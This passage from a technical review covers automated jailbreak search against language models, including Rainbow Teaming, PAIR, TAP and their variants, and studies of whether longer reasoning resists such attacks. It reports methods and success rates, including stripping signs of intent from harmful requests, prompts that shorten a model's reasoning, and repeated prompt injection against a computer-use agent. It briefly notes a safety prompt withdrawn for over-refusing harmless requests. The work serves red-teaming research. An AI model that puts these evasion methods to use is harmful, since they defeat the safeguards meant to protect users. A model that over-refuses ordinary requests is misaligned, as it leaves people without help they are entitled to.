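Samvelyan and colleagues tested this by replacing the pairwise judge with Llama Guard's probability. That version had a higher success rate than the pairwise version when measured by Llama Guard, but a lower one when measured by GPT-4, which was not used in the search. It also nearly stopped updating the archive once the probabilities approached 1.0, while the pairwise version kept replacing prompts.

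A false positive from the evaluator ended the search in TAP, but in an archive it takes over one cell. If prompts are compared by score, a false positive with a perfect score can't be displaced, though a pairwise judge could still pick a later prompt over it.

Coarse scores also cause trouble at the lower end of the scale. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) ran MAP-Elites with a judge that looked for refusal phrases. No attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.4, the value for an ambiguous answer, so the scores didn't show which of the attacks with ambiguous answers were closer to working. A pairwise judge could have ranked those answers.

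Comparisons take more computation, however. The judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared each pair of answers in both orders and gave several votes, because models tend to favour an answer based on its position. Judging took four of the seven model calls in each iteration.

### Results in 2024

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 rated about 92% of the archive's prompts as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The success rate was about 90% or higher against the larger Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. On a sample of 100 responses, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 81% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with one another (83%). The annotators were four of the paper's authors, though they didn't know what success rate to expect.

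A system prompt that stressed safety cut the attacks' success rate on Llama 2-chat 7B, as judged by GPT-4, from 92% to 51%. Meta had already withdrawn that prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

To test whether reusing earlier prompts across cells helped, the researchers ran one version that wrote every prompt from scratch and another that mutated prompts only within their own cells. Both did worse than the full method against Llama 2-chat 7B. In a separate experiment, the researchers searched for trivia questions that the 7B model got wrong and the 70B model got right. The search filled 97% of the grid with a mean fitness of 0.91 when it built on earlier questions, and 90% with a mean fitness of 0.79 when it wrote questions from scratch.

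The prompts transferred unevenly to other models. Prompts from archives built against Llama 3 succeeded 82% of the time on Mistral and 66% on GPT-4o, counting a prompt as successful if any of four responses was unsafe. Prompts from archives built against Mistral succeeded only 10% of the time on Llama 3 and 1% on Llama 2. Similarly, the PAIR prompts that transferred best were those that had broken a well-defended model.

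### A share of the archive, not of fixed goals

Rainbow Teaming's 92% is the share of prompts in the final archive that draw an unsafe answer, while PAIR's success rate counts fixed goals instead. Within a category such as fraud, Rainbow Teaming can use any request that works, so if the target refuses one, the mutator can produce a milder one.

Rainbow Teaming also makes many attempts. Each iteration sent the target 16 to 32 prompts. Over 2,000 iterations, that comes to roughly 240 to 490 prompts per cell after filtering, compared with PAIR's limit of 90 per goal.

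Samvelyan and colleagues also ran a version with fixed goals, using the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench and ten attack styles for each. The target was evidently Llama 2-chat 7B. They ran PAIR with the same attacker model and counted a prompt as successful if any of four responses was harmful.

| | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tested | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Behaviours broken (JailbreakBench classifier) | 1 | 7 |
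| Behaviours broken (Llama Guard) | 11 | 41 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Rainbow Teaming succeeded on more behaviours than PAIR, and its prompts were more varied. But by the benchmark's classifier, it succeeded on only 7 of 100 fixed goals. The target seems to be the same model that had given unsafe answers to 92% of the prompts in an archive. The comparison counts the prompts tested but not the queries used during the search, so it doesn't show which method needs fewer queries.

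The success rate also depends on how success is defined. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used MAP-Elites on four generations of Google's Gemma models and again reported success as a share of archive entries. The first version of the paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. The revised version counts only harmful answers, which lowered the rate from 68.7% to 33.7% for Gemma 3 and from 33.9% to 12.3% for Gemma 4.

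### Training on the archive

An archive can also serve as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, 1,500 prompts in all, and had the 70B model write safe refusals to the prompts in 12 of them. They then fine-tuned the 7B model on these refusals and tested it on the other three archives:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 300 held-out archive prompts (GPT-4 judge) | 92% | 0.3% |
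| PAIR on JailbreakBench (Llama Guard judge) | 14% | 0% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming run (GPT-4 judge) | 92% | 39% |

The first row is a static test on held-out prompts, where fine-tuning almost eliminated successful attacks. When the search ran again and adapted to the new model, it still filled 39% of the archive with working attacks. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the static test greatly overstated the improvement. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, and grade-school mathematics went from 22.4% to 21.9%.

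Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), reports that developers used Rainbow Teaming to test and improve the safety of Llama 3. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes collecting archive prompts to train a reasoning model.

### RainbowPlus

Rainbow Teaming's output is limited by the size of its grid, because each cell keeps only one prompt. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, removed this limit and changed the fitness function. The judge gives each new prompt $x$ the score

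$$f(x) = P(\text{the judge labels the target's answer unsafe}),$$

and the cell keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6. Since new prompts no longer have to beat an occupant, the program can write 20 at a time and score them in parallel.

The clearest gain is in volume. Against Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus kept about 10,400 prompts where the original kept 100. Success rates rose too. With one of the six starting datasets, they were:

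| Version | Success rate on Ministral 8B |
|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 54.4% |
| RainbowPlus, all prompts | 87.4% |
| RainbowPlus, best prompt in each cell | 95.6% |

The paper's abstract gives the count of 10,400 prompts alongside the 95.6% rate, but that rate is for the version with one prompt per cell. The diversity score, which was about the same as the original's, is also based on one prompt per cell, so it doesn't show how varied the 10,400 prompts are.

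RainbowPlus returns to a kind of score that Samvelyan and colleagues found a search could exploit. It used the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 as the judge during the search and the 8-billion-parameter version as the final judge. If the two versions make the same mistakes, some of the measured gain could come from attacks that both wrongly count as successful. The original Rainbow Teaming method also did unusually badly in this comparison, scoring between 3% and 64% depending on the target and dataset. This may be partly because the mutator had only 3 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion in the 2024 experiments.

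Dang and colleagues also tested RainbowPlus on HarmBench, where the goals are fixed. On ten older open models, its attack success rate averaged 93.8%, compared with 47.9% for PAIR and 54.2% for TAP. On two closed models, it was 29% (GPT-4o Mini) and 6% (GPT-4.1 Nano), which brought the average over all twelve to 81.1%. The PAIR and TAP figures come from earlier papers rather than new runs, so differences in judging may account for some of the gap.

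### What counts as a different attack

In both methods, people choose the rows and columns in advance. The search can't record a weakness that doesn't fit any cell, and two prompts in different cells may rely on the same trick.

Another way to measure variety is to compare the prompts' words or their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue against this because prompts with different wording can use the same strategy. They kept a grid of risk categories and styles and trained several attackers to specialise in different parts of it, partly because reinforcement learning tends to make a single attacker repetitive.

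*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) replaces the grid with an algorithm that groups similar prompts during the search. The groups depended heavily on the measure of similarity. Embeddings produced groups that mostly covered one topic each. A model that judged whether one prompt implied another could produce a few large groups with mixed topics, depending on the clustering method. In every configuration, the highest-scoring prompts became less varied as the search went on, and more groups did not reliably prevent this.

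In *EvoFlint*, Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) kept the risk categories but replaced the fixed styles with a measure of distance between descriptions of strategies. Each strategy is a plan for a conversation of up to ten turns. On 159 fixed HarmBench behaviours, EvoFlint succeeded 35.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59.7% against GPT-5.4. TAP, using the same attacker model, scored 3.1% and 8.8%. Each method ran with its own default settings, so the budgets weren't equal, and TAP doesn't use multi-turn conversations.

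EvoFlint's results by category are a good reason to search widely. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, its overall success rate was 35.8%, but it succeeded on 91% of cybercrime behaviours and never on chemical and biological ones. A developer would need this breakdown to know what to fix.

### Reasoning mutators and reasoning targets

Little has been published on quality-diversity search with reasoning models. Many of the targets in 2025 and 2026 were still ordinary chat models. EvoFlint's targets included models that can reason, but Qiao and colleagues don't state whether they switched reasoning on.

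The most relevant experiment is in *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, to write the mutations. The targets were the older Llama-3-8B and two reasoning models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5-mini itself. The MAP-Elites grid sorted prompts into 625 cells by how indirect they were and how much authority they claimed. Each method had 15,000 queries per target. The table shows how many cells contained an attack with a harm score above 0.5.

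| Target | MAP-Elites | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 370 | 291 | 255 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 146 | 73 | 68 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, MAP-Elites found twice as many vulnerable cells as PAIR, even though PAIR's prompts covered more of the grid (63% of cells, compared with 36%). Counting vulnerable cells favors MAP-Elites because it is designed to fill the grid with high-scoring prompts.

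The zeros for GPT-5-mini are harder to interpret. All three methods, and even random prompts, reached a maximum score of exactly 0.50, which suggests the scoring may have imposed the limit. Munshi and colleagues also capped the target's output at 500 tokens. If the cap included the chain of thought, it could have cut off answers before they became harmful.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The three targets differ in size, age and safety training, and no run compared the same target or mutator with reasoning on and off.

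## Longer reasoning as a defence: the o1 experiments and their limits

In January 2025, OpenAI published experiments that tried to isolate the effect of reasoning by attacking the same models several times and changing only how long they reasoned. The targets were o1-preview and o1-mini, two of its first reasoning models. Many attacks worked less often as the models reasoned for longer, and some almost stopped working. But longer reasoning made little difference when an attacking language model tried to make the targets comply with ordinary harmful requests, the test closest to PAIR and TAP.

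### Why thinking might protect a target

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons why jailbreaks still work on safety-trained chat models. The models have to answer at once, and they must guess the safety rules from labelled examples. A model with time to think could recall the rule itself, consider what the user wants and notice a disguised request. In one example, a user encoded a request and told o1 not to write out the decoded text. o1 decoded the request in its chain of thought, recognised the trick, went through the relevant policy and refused.

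Deliberative alignment is the training method behind this behaviour. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, shows it a written safety policy and a prompt, and collects chains of thought that refer to the policy. A second model, which can also read the policy, filters out the poor ones. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the examples and fine-tunes the first model on them, so that it learns to recall the policy. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, with the second model supplying the reward. People write the policy but none of the example answers. *STAR-1* (2025) adapts the method to open models, and *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* uses reinforcement learning for a similar purpose.

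OpenAI reports that o1 resisted known jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without refusing harmless requests more often. The four models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of training.

There is also some evidence that reasoning doesn't help a model notice a disguised attack. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared how well models could label prompts as attacks with and without a little reasoning (1,024 tokens for Claude and Gemini models, the "low" setting for GPT models). Every model did better without reasoning. But these models had explicit instructions to look for attacks. A model answering a user has to think of checking for them itself, and reasoning might help more with that.

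### An adaptive attacker against o1

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) asked the two o1 models for different amounts of reasoning and measured how much computation the models used. They didn't train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

The adaptive attack in the o1 experiments was a loop much like PAIR, with a smaller reasoning model as the attacker and up to 25 attempts. PAIR gives its attacker a set of persuasion strategies, but this attacker could try any approach.

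In one set of tests, the target had to solve a maths problem while ignoring text that the attacker had written between two markers. The attack succeeded if the target gave a particular wrong answer: 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The task is artificial, but it leaves no doubt about whether an attack succeeded. Attacks succeeded less often as the target did more reasoning.

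Part of this downward trend could appear even if thinking had no effect, because of how the charts may measure computation. They plot the attacker's success against the computation the target uses over the whole run, which ends at the first success or the 25th try. If that figure is a total, runs with repeated failures will show more computation simply because the target has answered more prompts. The fixed attacks described below don't have this problem, and most of them show a similar trend.

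The other main test used harmful questions from StrongREJECT. The attacker could send any prompt that might draw out information relevant to the original question. Zaremba and colleagues found little evidence that more reasoning helped, and the attacker succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning.

They blame the scoring for this. The judge compared the target's answer with the original harmful question, but the target had seen only the attacker's rewritten version. One of the attacker's first steps was usually to remove any sign of bad intent. Since much of the information also has legitimate uses, the target could follow OpenAI's policy correctly, however long it reasoned, and still produce an answer that the judge counted as a jailbreak.

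This explanation is plausible, and scoring the same answers against OpenAI's own policy would test it. Even if it is right, the attacker still got information relevant to a harmful question. Longer reasoning can help a model apply its policy, but it won't stop the model from giving an answer that the policy permits.

### Fixed attacks and human testers

Zaremba and colleagues also ran several attacks that didn't adapt to the target's answers:

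| Attack | Task | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Many examples of the wrong behaviour in the prompt | Maths problems | Success falls towards zero |
| Instructions planted in a web page | Answering questions from the page | Success falls to zero in most settings |
| 35 published jailbreaks | 60 harmful questions | Robustness rises almost steadily |
| Many examples of the wrong behaviour in the prompt | Reworded harmful questions | No clear benefit; success reaches 25% |

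For the 35 published jailbreaks, each question's score came from the worst 10% of the responses. This approximates an attacker who already knows which of them work best on that question. More reasoning clearly helped against this static attack but not against the adaptive attacker, even though the questions came from the same benchmark. Some of the difference may come from the choice of questions, because the static test included only those that violated OpenAI's policies.

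A test with human attackers gives a better idea of how much reasoning helps under those policies. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
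| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The red-teamers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, the differences between the middle three levels could easily be noise. The bottom row probably exaggerates the benefit, because level 1 received only prompts that had worked against longer reasoning, while level 5 received only prompts that had worked against shorter reasoning.

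Twice as many attempts is a real improvement, but it wouldn't stop a persistent attacker. An average of 11.0 attempts per success corresponds to a success rate of about 9% per try, and 22.6 to about 4%. If the tries were independent, fifty of them would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-1/11.0)^{50} \approx 99\% \quad\text{or}\quad 1-(1-1/22.6)^{50} \approx 90\%.$$

An attacker can also target the reasoning process. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made the models reason less, which made them easier to attack, although it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

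A longer chain of thought isn't a sign that a particular answer is safer. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, but difficult cases might also cause both the long reasoning and the failures.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

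OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought from users, so these experiments judged only the final answer. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models, whose reasoning anyone can read. They set reasoning limits ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They made a model answer when it reached its limit and prompted it to continue if it stopped early.

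They scored the final answers and the chains of thought separately. The table gives examples of how robustness, the share of cases in which the model behaved safely, changed between the shortest and longest limits:

| Test | Final answer only | Chain of thought only |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring planted instructions | About 35% to 75% (QwQ-32B) | About 90% to below 20% (R1-Qwen-14B) |
| Keeping a secret in the prompt | About 60% to 80% (QwQ-32B) | Fell by roughly 60% (R1-Qwen-14B) |
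| Refusing harmful requests | About 70% throughout (Qwen3-8B) | Fell by 20% to 40% (several models) |

The first column broadly agrees with the o1 results. Longer reasoning helped when the model had a clear instruction to follow, but made little difference on harmful requests. No attacker was adapting the prompts, so the result on harmful requests doesn't show how longer reasoning would affect a search like PAIR.

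The second column shows the opposite trend. Wu and colleagues explain it with a simple probability argument. If every token of reasoning has at least a small chance $p$ of revealing something harmful or secret, the chance that a chain of $L$ tokens reveals it somewhere is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p = 0.0001$, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The formula is the same as for best-of-N, with tokens in place of attempts. The assumption of a minimum risk per token is strong, because the risk may drop once a model has decided to refuse. Even without it, the chance of a leak somewhere in the text can't decrease as the text gets longer.

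How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. If a secret or a set of harmful instructions appears in visible reasoning, it has leaked even if the final answer omits it. But an attacker who plants instructions usually wants to change the model's output. Wu and colleagues accept that the steep fall in the first row is therefore less worrying in practice.

Hiding the chain of thought only partly solves the problem. Some models can use tools while they reason, so an attack could cause a harmful action before the final answer. In a simulation, one model's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Hidden reasoning can also leak. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which participants extracted it at least ten times each from o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

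### Does a model need to be robust already?

Longer reasoning helped much less against images altered to mislead image classifiers. The attack success rate on a version of o1 that can read images fell only from 46% to 39%. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and proposes the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis to explain them. The hypothesis is that extra computation helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. If an attack has distorted what the model perceives, the model may be unable to follow its safety instructions however long it reasons. Models that are already fairly robust should therefore gain the most.

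They tested three versions of LLaVA, a model that reads images, with different amounts of training on attacked pictures. The attack altered an image step by step until the model described an object wrongly. As a cheap substitute for longer reasoning, the researchers repeated an instruction to resist the attack. The table shows the average number of steps needed for a successful attack:

| Training on attacked images | No instruction | Five copies of the instruction |
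|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The hypothesis predicts this pattern. In a further test on a true reasoning model, thousands of tokens of reasoning significantly improved robustness only after the model's image-reading component had been trained to resist attacks.

Another test by McDonald and colleagues is less convincing. On 200 attacked images, step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 9.5 percentage points for the lightly trained LLaVA and by 6.5 points for the untrained version. They count the first gain as a benefit and the second as no significant benefit, although the two differ by only six images.

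These experiments are mostly about images, and it isn't clear how far the results apply to jailbreaks in ordinary language, since a model can usually interpret a persuasive prompt. The hypothesis might explain why reasoning does little against inputs that a model can't interpret properly, but the adaptive attacker seems to have beaten o1 on harmful questions by finding requests that the policy arguably allowed.

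### Holding the attacker's effort constant

The final-answer results suggest that a model that thinks for longer often fails less when the attack and its budget stay the same. They don't show that reasoning models are safer in use, because attackers can respond by making more attempts or using more computation on each one, as they do in later experiments.

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) gives one of the clearest examples of reasoning helping a model resist an adaptive attack. TEMPEST searches a tree of conversations, with up to six branches of five turns each in this study. It succeeded on 97% of JailbreakBench behaviours against Kimi K2 and 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking. The attack sent 1,269 queries to Kimi K2 and 2,804 to Kimi K2 Thinking, or about 13 and 67 per success, so reasoning seems to have increased the queries needed for each success about fivefold.

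Moonshot AI released the pair as separate models, so differences in training may account for some of the gap, although Young treats them as a controlled comparison. The experiment also doesn't show how the 42% would change with a larger budget. Reasoning didn't guarantee robustness either, since Cogito 2.1, which Young lists as a reasoning model, failed on 96% of behaviours.

Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed, even when the model is reasoning. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested with extended thinking while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without additional safeguards, prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, however, all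 200 attempts failed.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 50% chance of success. Two versions of a model had similar attack success rates but differed by about 11 trillion operations on this measure. A success rate at one fixed budget would not have shown that difference.

Reasoning models differ in how well they resist the same attack. In *Safety Paradox*, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) tested a single-query jailbreak. With reasoning effort set to low, it succeeded 33.7% of the time on GPT-5 and 93.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models can reason, so the gap probably reflects other differences between them, though "low" may not mean the same amount of reasoning for each developer.

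Newer models aren't always harder to break. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found that static disguises worked in at most 0.2% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while TAP succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. TAP's rate against the later Fable 5.1 was 8.8%, although that test used a newer attacker model. Much of Fable 5's advantage came from returning no answer to many prompts. Among prompts that received an answer, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Franco didn't vary reasoning effort, so these figures don't show what the models' reasoning contributed.

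The harm from a successful jailbreak also depends on how capable the jailbroken model stays. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models. Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. A stronger model might therefore do more harm when jailbroken, even if it is jailbroken less often.

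## PAIR and TAP run against models that reason

PAIR and TAP were designed for targets that return a single piece of text. A reasoning model produces a chain of thought and then an answer, so a tester has to decide which of these the judge scores, which the attacker reads and how much the target may write. These choices can change the success rate considerably, and they may explain a sharp rise in TAP's success against two reasoning models.

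### What the judge and the attacker read

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* ran PAIR against an open model but gave the attacker and the judge only the final answer. Those are the conditions an attacker faces with a closed model that hides its reasoning. An attacker targeting an open model can realistically read the reasoning chain too, which probably helps, because the chain may reveal which part of a prompt led the target to refuse. The results could therefore understate what an attacker who reads the chain could do.

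Researchers also disagree about what to score. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) labels a response as refusal or compliance from the final answer alone. *HarmThoughts* criticises this practice because it hides where the failure began. Under a jailbreak prompt, a model may suppress an initial refusal, justify complying and break the task into steps before it writes anything openly harmful. A judge built for short answers may also mislabel long chains of reasoning. *SafeChain* (2025) tested several judges on such responses and found that Llama Guard performed well on every metric.

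The choice matters most when a model reasons harmfully and then refuses, which seems to be uncommon in ordinary reasoning models. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) used 1,000 harmful prompts and scored the reasoning and the answers separately. Most frontier models rarely produced harmful reasoning, and when the reasoning was harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too.

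In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models to draft a short summary of the answer they would give, even to a harmful request. The model then checks the draft against safety policies and either answers or refuses. They reason that a harmful answer is easier to recognise than a disguised request. A judge that read the whole output could mark this model as unsafe even when the check had worked. Cao and colleagues hide the draft from users and score only the final answer. For an open model, whose reasoning users can read, separate rates for the reasoning and the answer would be more informative.

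### Token limits and the cost of a query

PAIR's original limit of 150 tokens per response is far too short for many reasoning models. In *RedPhys* (2026), which tests models that interpret images of the physical world, Qwen3.5-9B wrote 76 tokens on average with reasoning off, 1,958 at medium effort and 2,080 at high effort.

A 150-token limit would cut off most chains of that length before the answer began. The judge would then receive unfinished reasoning, which might neither refuse the request nor comply with it. A judge that checks for refusal phrases would probably count this as a successful attack, while one that checks for harmful instructions would probably count it as a failed one.

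Longer outputs also make each query more expensive. At the average output lengths in *RedPhys*, a full PAIR run of 90 queries would produce about 7,000 output tokens per goal with reasoning off and 176,000 at medium effort. Cao and colleagues ran PAIR and TAP live against the small models they had trained, but sent only ready-made prompts to o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 because adaptive attacks use so many tokens.

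Reasoning doesn't always use more tokens, though. On harmful questions, one of their trained models averaged 398 tokens per response, compared with 538 for the original Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals are short, while a jailbroken model may write until it reaches its token limit.

### Why GCG broke the reasoning format and PAIR did not

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* introduces a training method called TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety). The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 that had no reasoning ability. They first fine-tuned it lightly on about 3,600 examples of DeepSeek-R1 reasoning about harmful prompts, then used reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. The harmful ones came from a pool that included 800 prompts from a Rainbow Teaming search against the fine-tuned model, so the training could address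 that model's own weaknesses.

The reward for each response was

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_f \times \begin{cases} r_s & \text{for a harmful prompt,}\\ r_n & \text{for a harmless prompt.}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_f$ is 1 if the response has the markers that open and close the reasoning, in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The safety reward $r_s$ ignores the chain of thought and is higher when a moderation tool finds the answer less harmful. The reward $r_n$ measures how well the model completed a harmless task. The harmless prompts were needed because the model, when trained on harmful prompts alone, learned to refuse everything and its reasoning degenerated.

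The researchers then attacked the model with PAIR and GCG, using HarmBench behaviours. For comparison, they gave another copy of the fine-tuned model further supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with the same prompts and a similar amount of computation. The defence rate in the table is the share of attacks that failed, counting only responses that contain the marker that ends the reasoning.

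| Attack | Measure | TARS | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Properly formatted responses | 99.89% | 94.79% |
| PAIR | Defence rate for those responses | 94.45% | 72.97% |
| GCG | Properly formatted responses | 68.65% | 91.85% |
| GCG | Defence rate for those responses | 92.79% | 82.73% |

PAIR succeeded on about 6% of properly formatted responses from TARS and 27% of those from the supervised model, which was trained to imitate another model's reasoning. Both models reason, so the gap reflects how they were trained. The team also used reinforcement learning to train a version that doesn't reason. It was safer than the supervised model against PAIR but less safe against GCG. TARS, which combines reasoning with reinforcement learning, was the safest against both.

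The two attacks affected the format differently because they optimise for different things. On an ordinary chat model, GCG targets the opening of the answer. Here the team targeted the text immediately after the marker that opens the reasoning, so the search pushed the model to start a harmful answer where its reasoning should have been. Targeting the actual answer would have required too much computation, because the whole chain of reasoning comes before it.

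PAIR's prompts are ordinary sentences, and in these runs its attacker model received only the final answer. Its search did not reward prompts for disrupting the reasoning.

Under GCG, the model sometimes wrote a harmful answer in place of its reasoning, closed the reasoning section and then gave a safe answer. In other cases, it began to comply and then switched to a refusal without closing the section, or it reasoned without stopping. If the closing marker was missing, the judge scored the whole output. TARS was still safe in 83.82% of these broken cases, compared with 78.90% for the supervised model.

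Scoring only the final answer probably makes both models look safer against GCG than they are. If a response contained a harmful answer followed by a safe one, the judge saw only the safe one, but an attacker who can run GCG can read both. This matters less for PAIR, which can attack a closed model that hides its reasoning.

Some of the protection may also arise before the reasoning starts. TARS separated harmful prompts from harmless ones more clearly in its internal representations before it had written any reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found a related pattern in other reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. At the first token of reasoning, the models' internal states already differed between responses that would end in refusal and those that would end in compliance. The difference shrank in the middle of the chain and grew again near the end.

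### Did TAP really work better on reasoning models?

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three reasoning models with similar models that don't reason, using garak, a toolkit that tests models with sets of attacks called probes. Across 35 probes, attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time on the reasoning models and 45.53% on the others. But attacks from the TAP probe succeeded about twice as often on the reasoning models, at 62.97% compared with 30.83%.

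| Non-reasoning and reasoning model | TAP, non-reasoning | TAP, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and QwQ-32B | 40.7% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 48.1% | 25.9% |

The overall average is weak evidence about TAP, which was only one of the 35 probes. Seventeen of the others were versions of "Do Anything Now", a well-known role-play jailbreak. Krishna and colleagues suggest that TAP may have exploited the models' chains of thought, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

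First, the probe probably didn't run TAP's search. The 2026 documentation for garak lists a live TAP probe, which is off by default, and one called TAPCached, which is on by default and replays prompts from an earlier TAP search. The success rates are also evidence that the cached version was used. All six TAP rates are multiples of 1/27, from 1 success in 27 (3.7%) to 22 in 27 (81.5%). A report in the AI vulnerability database AVID (2026) records nine attempts in a TAPCached run on another model. Krishna and colleagues sampled each probe three times, and nine prompts tried three times each would give 27 trials.

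If so, no attacker used the targets' answers to improve its prompts. The experiment measured how well nine old prompts transferred to new models, so it can't show whether reasoning makes a model more vulnerable to TAP's search.

Nine prompts is also a very small sample, although chance alone is unlikely to explain the DeepSeek result. DeepSeek-V3 failed once in 27 trials, while R1 failed 22 times, on at least eight of the nine prompts. In the Llama family, failures fell from 13 to 7, a difference that could come from just two prompts.

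The scoring may be a bigger problem. Krishna and colleagues say they counted only full compliance as a success. But the standard detector for garak's TAP probes looks for phrases from a list of ChatGPT refusals and counts a success if it finds none. By default, garak also limits responses to 150 tokens and leaves any chain of thought in the text. Krishna and colleagues don't say whether they changed these settings. If they didn't, many responses from R1 and QwQ may have ended mid-reasoning, before the model could refuse, and the detector would have counted them as jailbreaks.

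The same 150-token limit could have made reasoning models look safer on other probes. On probes asking for malicious web scripts, attacks succeeded in 37.2% of trials on DeepSeek-V3 and 0% on R1, perhaps because R1 ran out of tokens before it wrote any code. But attacks on R1 still succeeded in 64.2% of trials on the malware probes, which is harder to explain if the limit was cutting off its answers. Rerunning the tests with a higher limit and the reasoning removed would show whether the limit made reasoning models look safer.

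The paired models differ in more than reasoning. The non-reasoning Qwen model specialises in code, and the two Llama models differ in size and come from different developers. The DeepSeek models are more closely matched, with the same number of parameters, but their training also differed.

Another test on DeepSeek models produced the opposite result. Cao and colleagues took prompts that PAIR had developed against GPT-4o mini and sent them to newer versions of V3 and R1. The prompts succeeded 82.4% of the time on V3 and 30.0% on R1. This comparison isn't clean either, because the R1 test added a safety-reflection step. Still, R1 doesn't seem generally easier to break than V3 with stored prompts, and the results may depend heavily on which prompts the tester has.

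### Changing the reasoning in the same model

The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate in a model that lets users turn it on and off. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) compared the two modes in three Qwen3 models, using about 2,000 fixed harmful prompts. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) used four attack methods on smaller Qwen3 models and also found a higher risk with thinking on. *RedPhys* tested Qwen3.5-9B with prompt injection. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6-Terra, without retraining the attacker for each level of reasoning effort.

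| Target | Test | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed harmful prompts | 35.4% (off) | 41.4% (on) |
| Qwen3-14B | Fixed harmful prompts | 32.3% (off) | 35.6% (on) |
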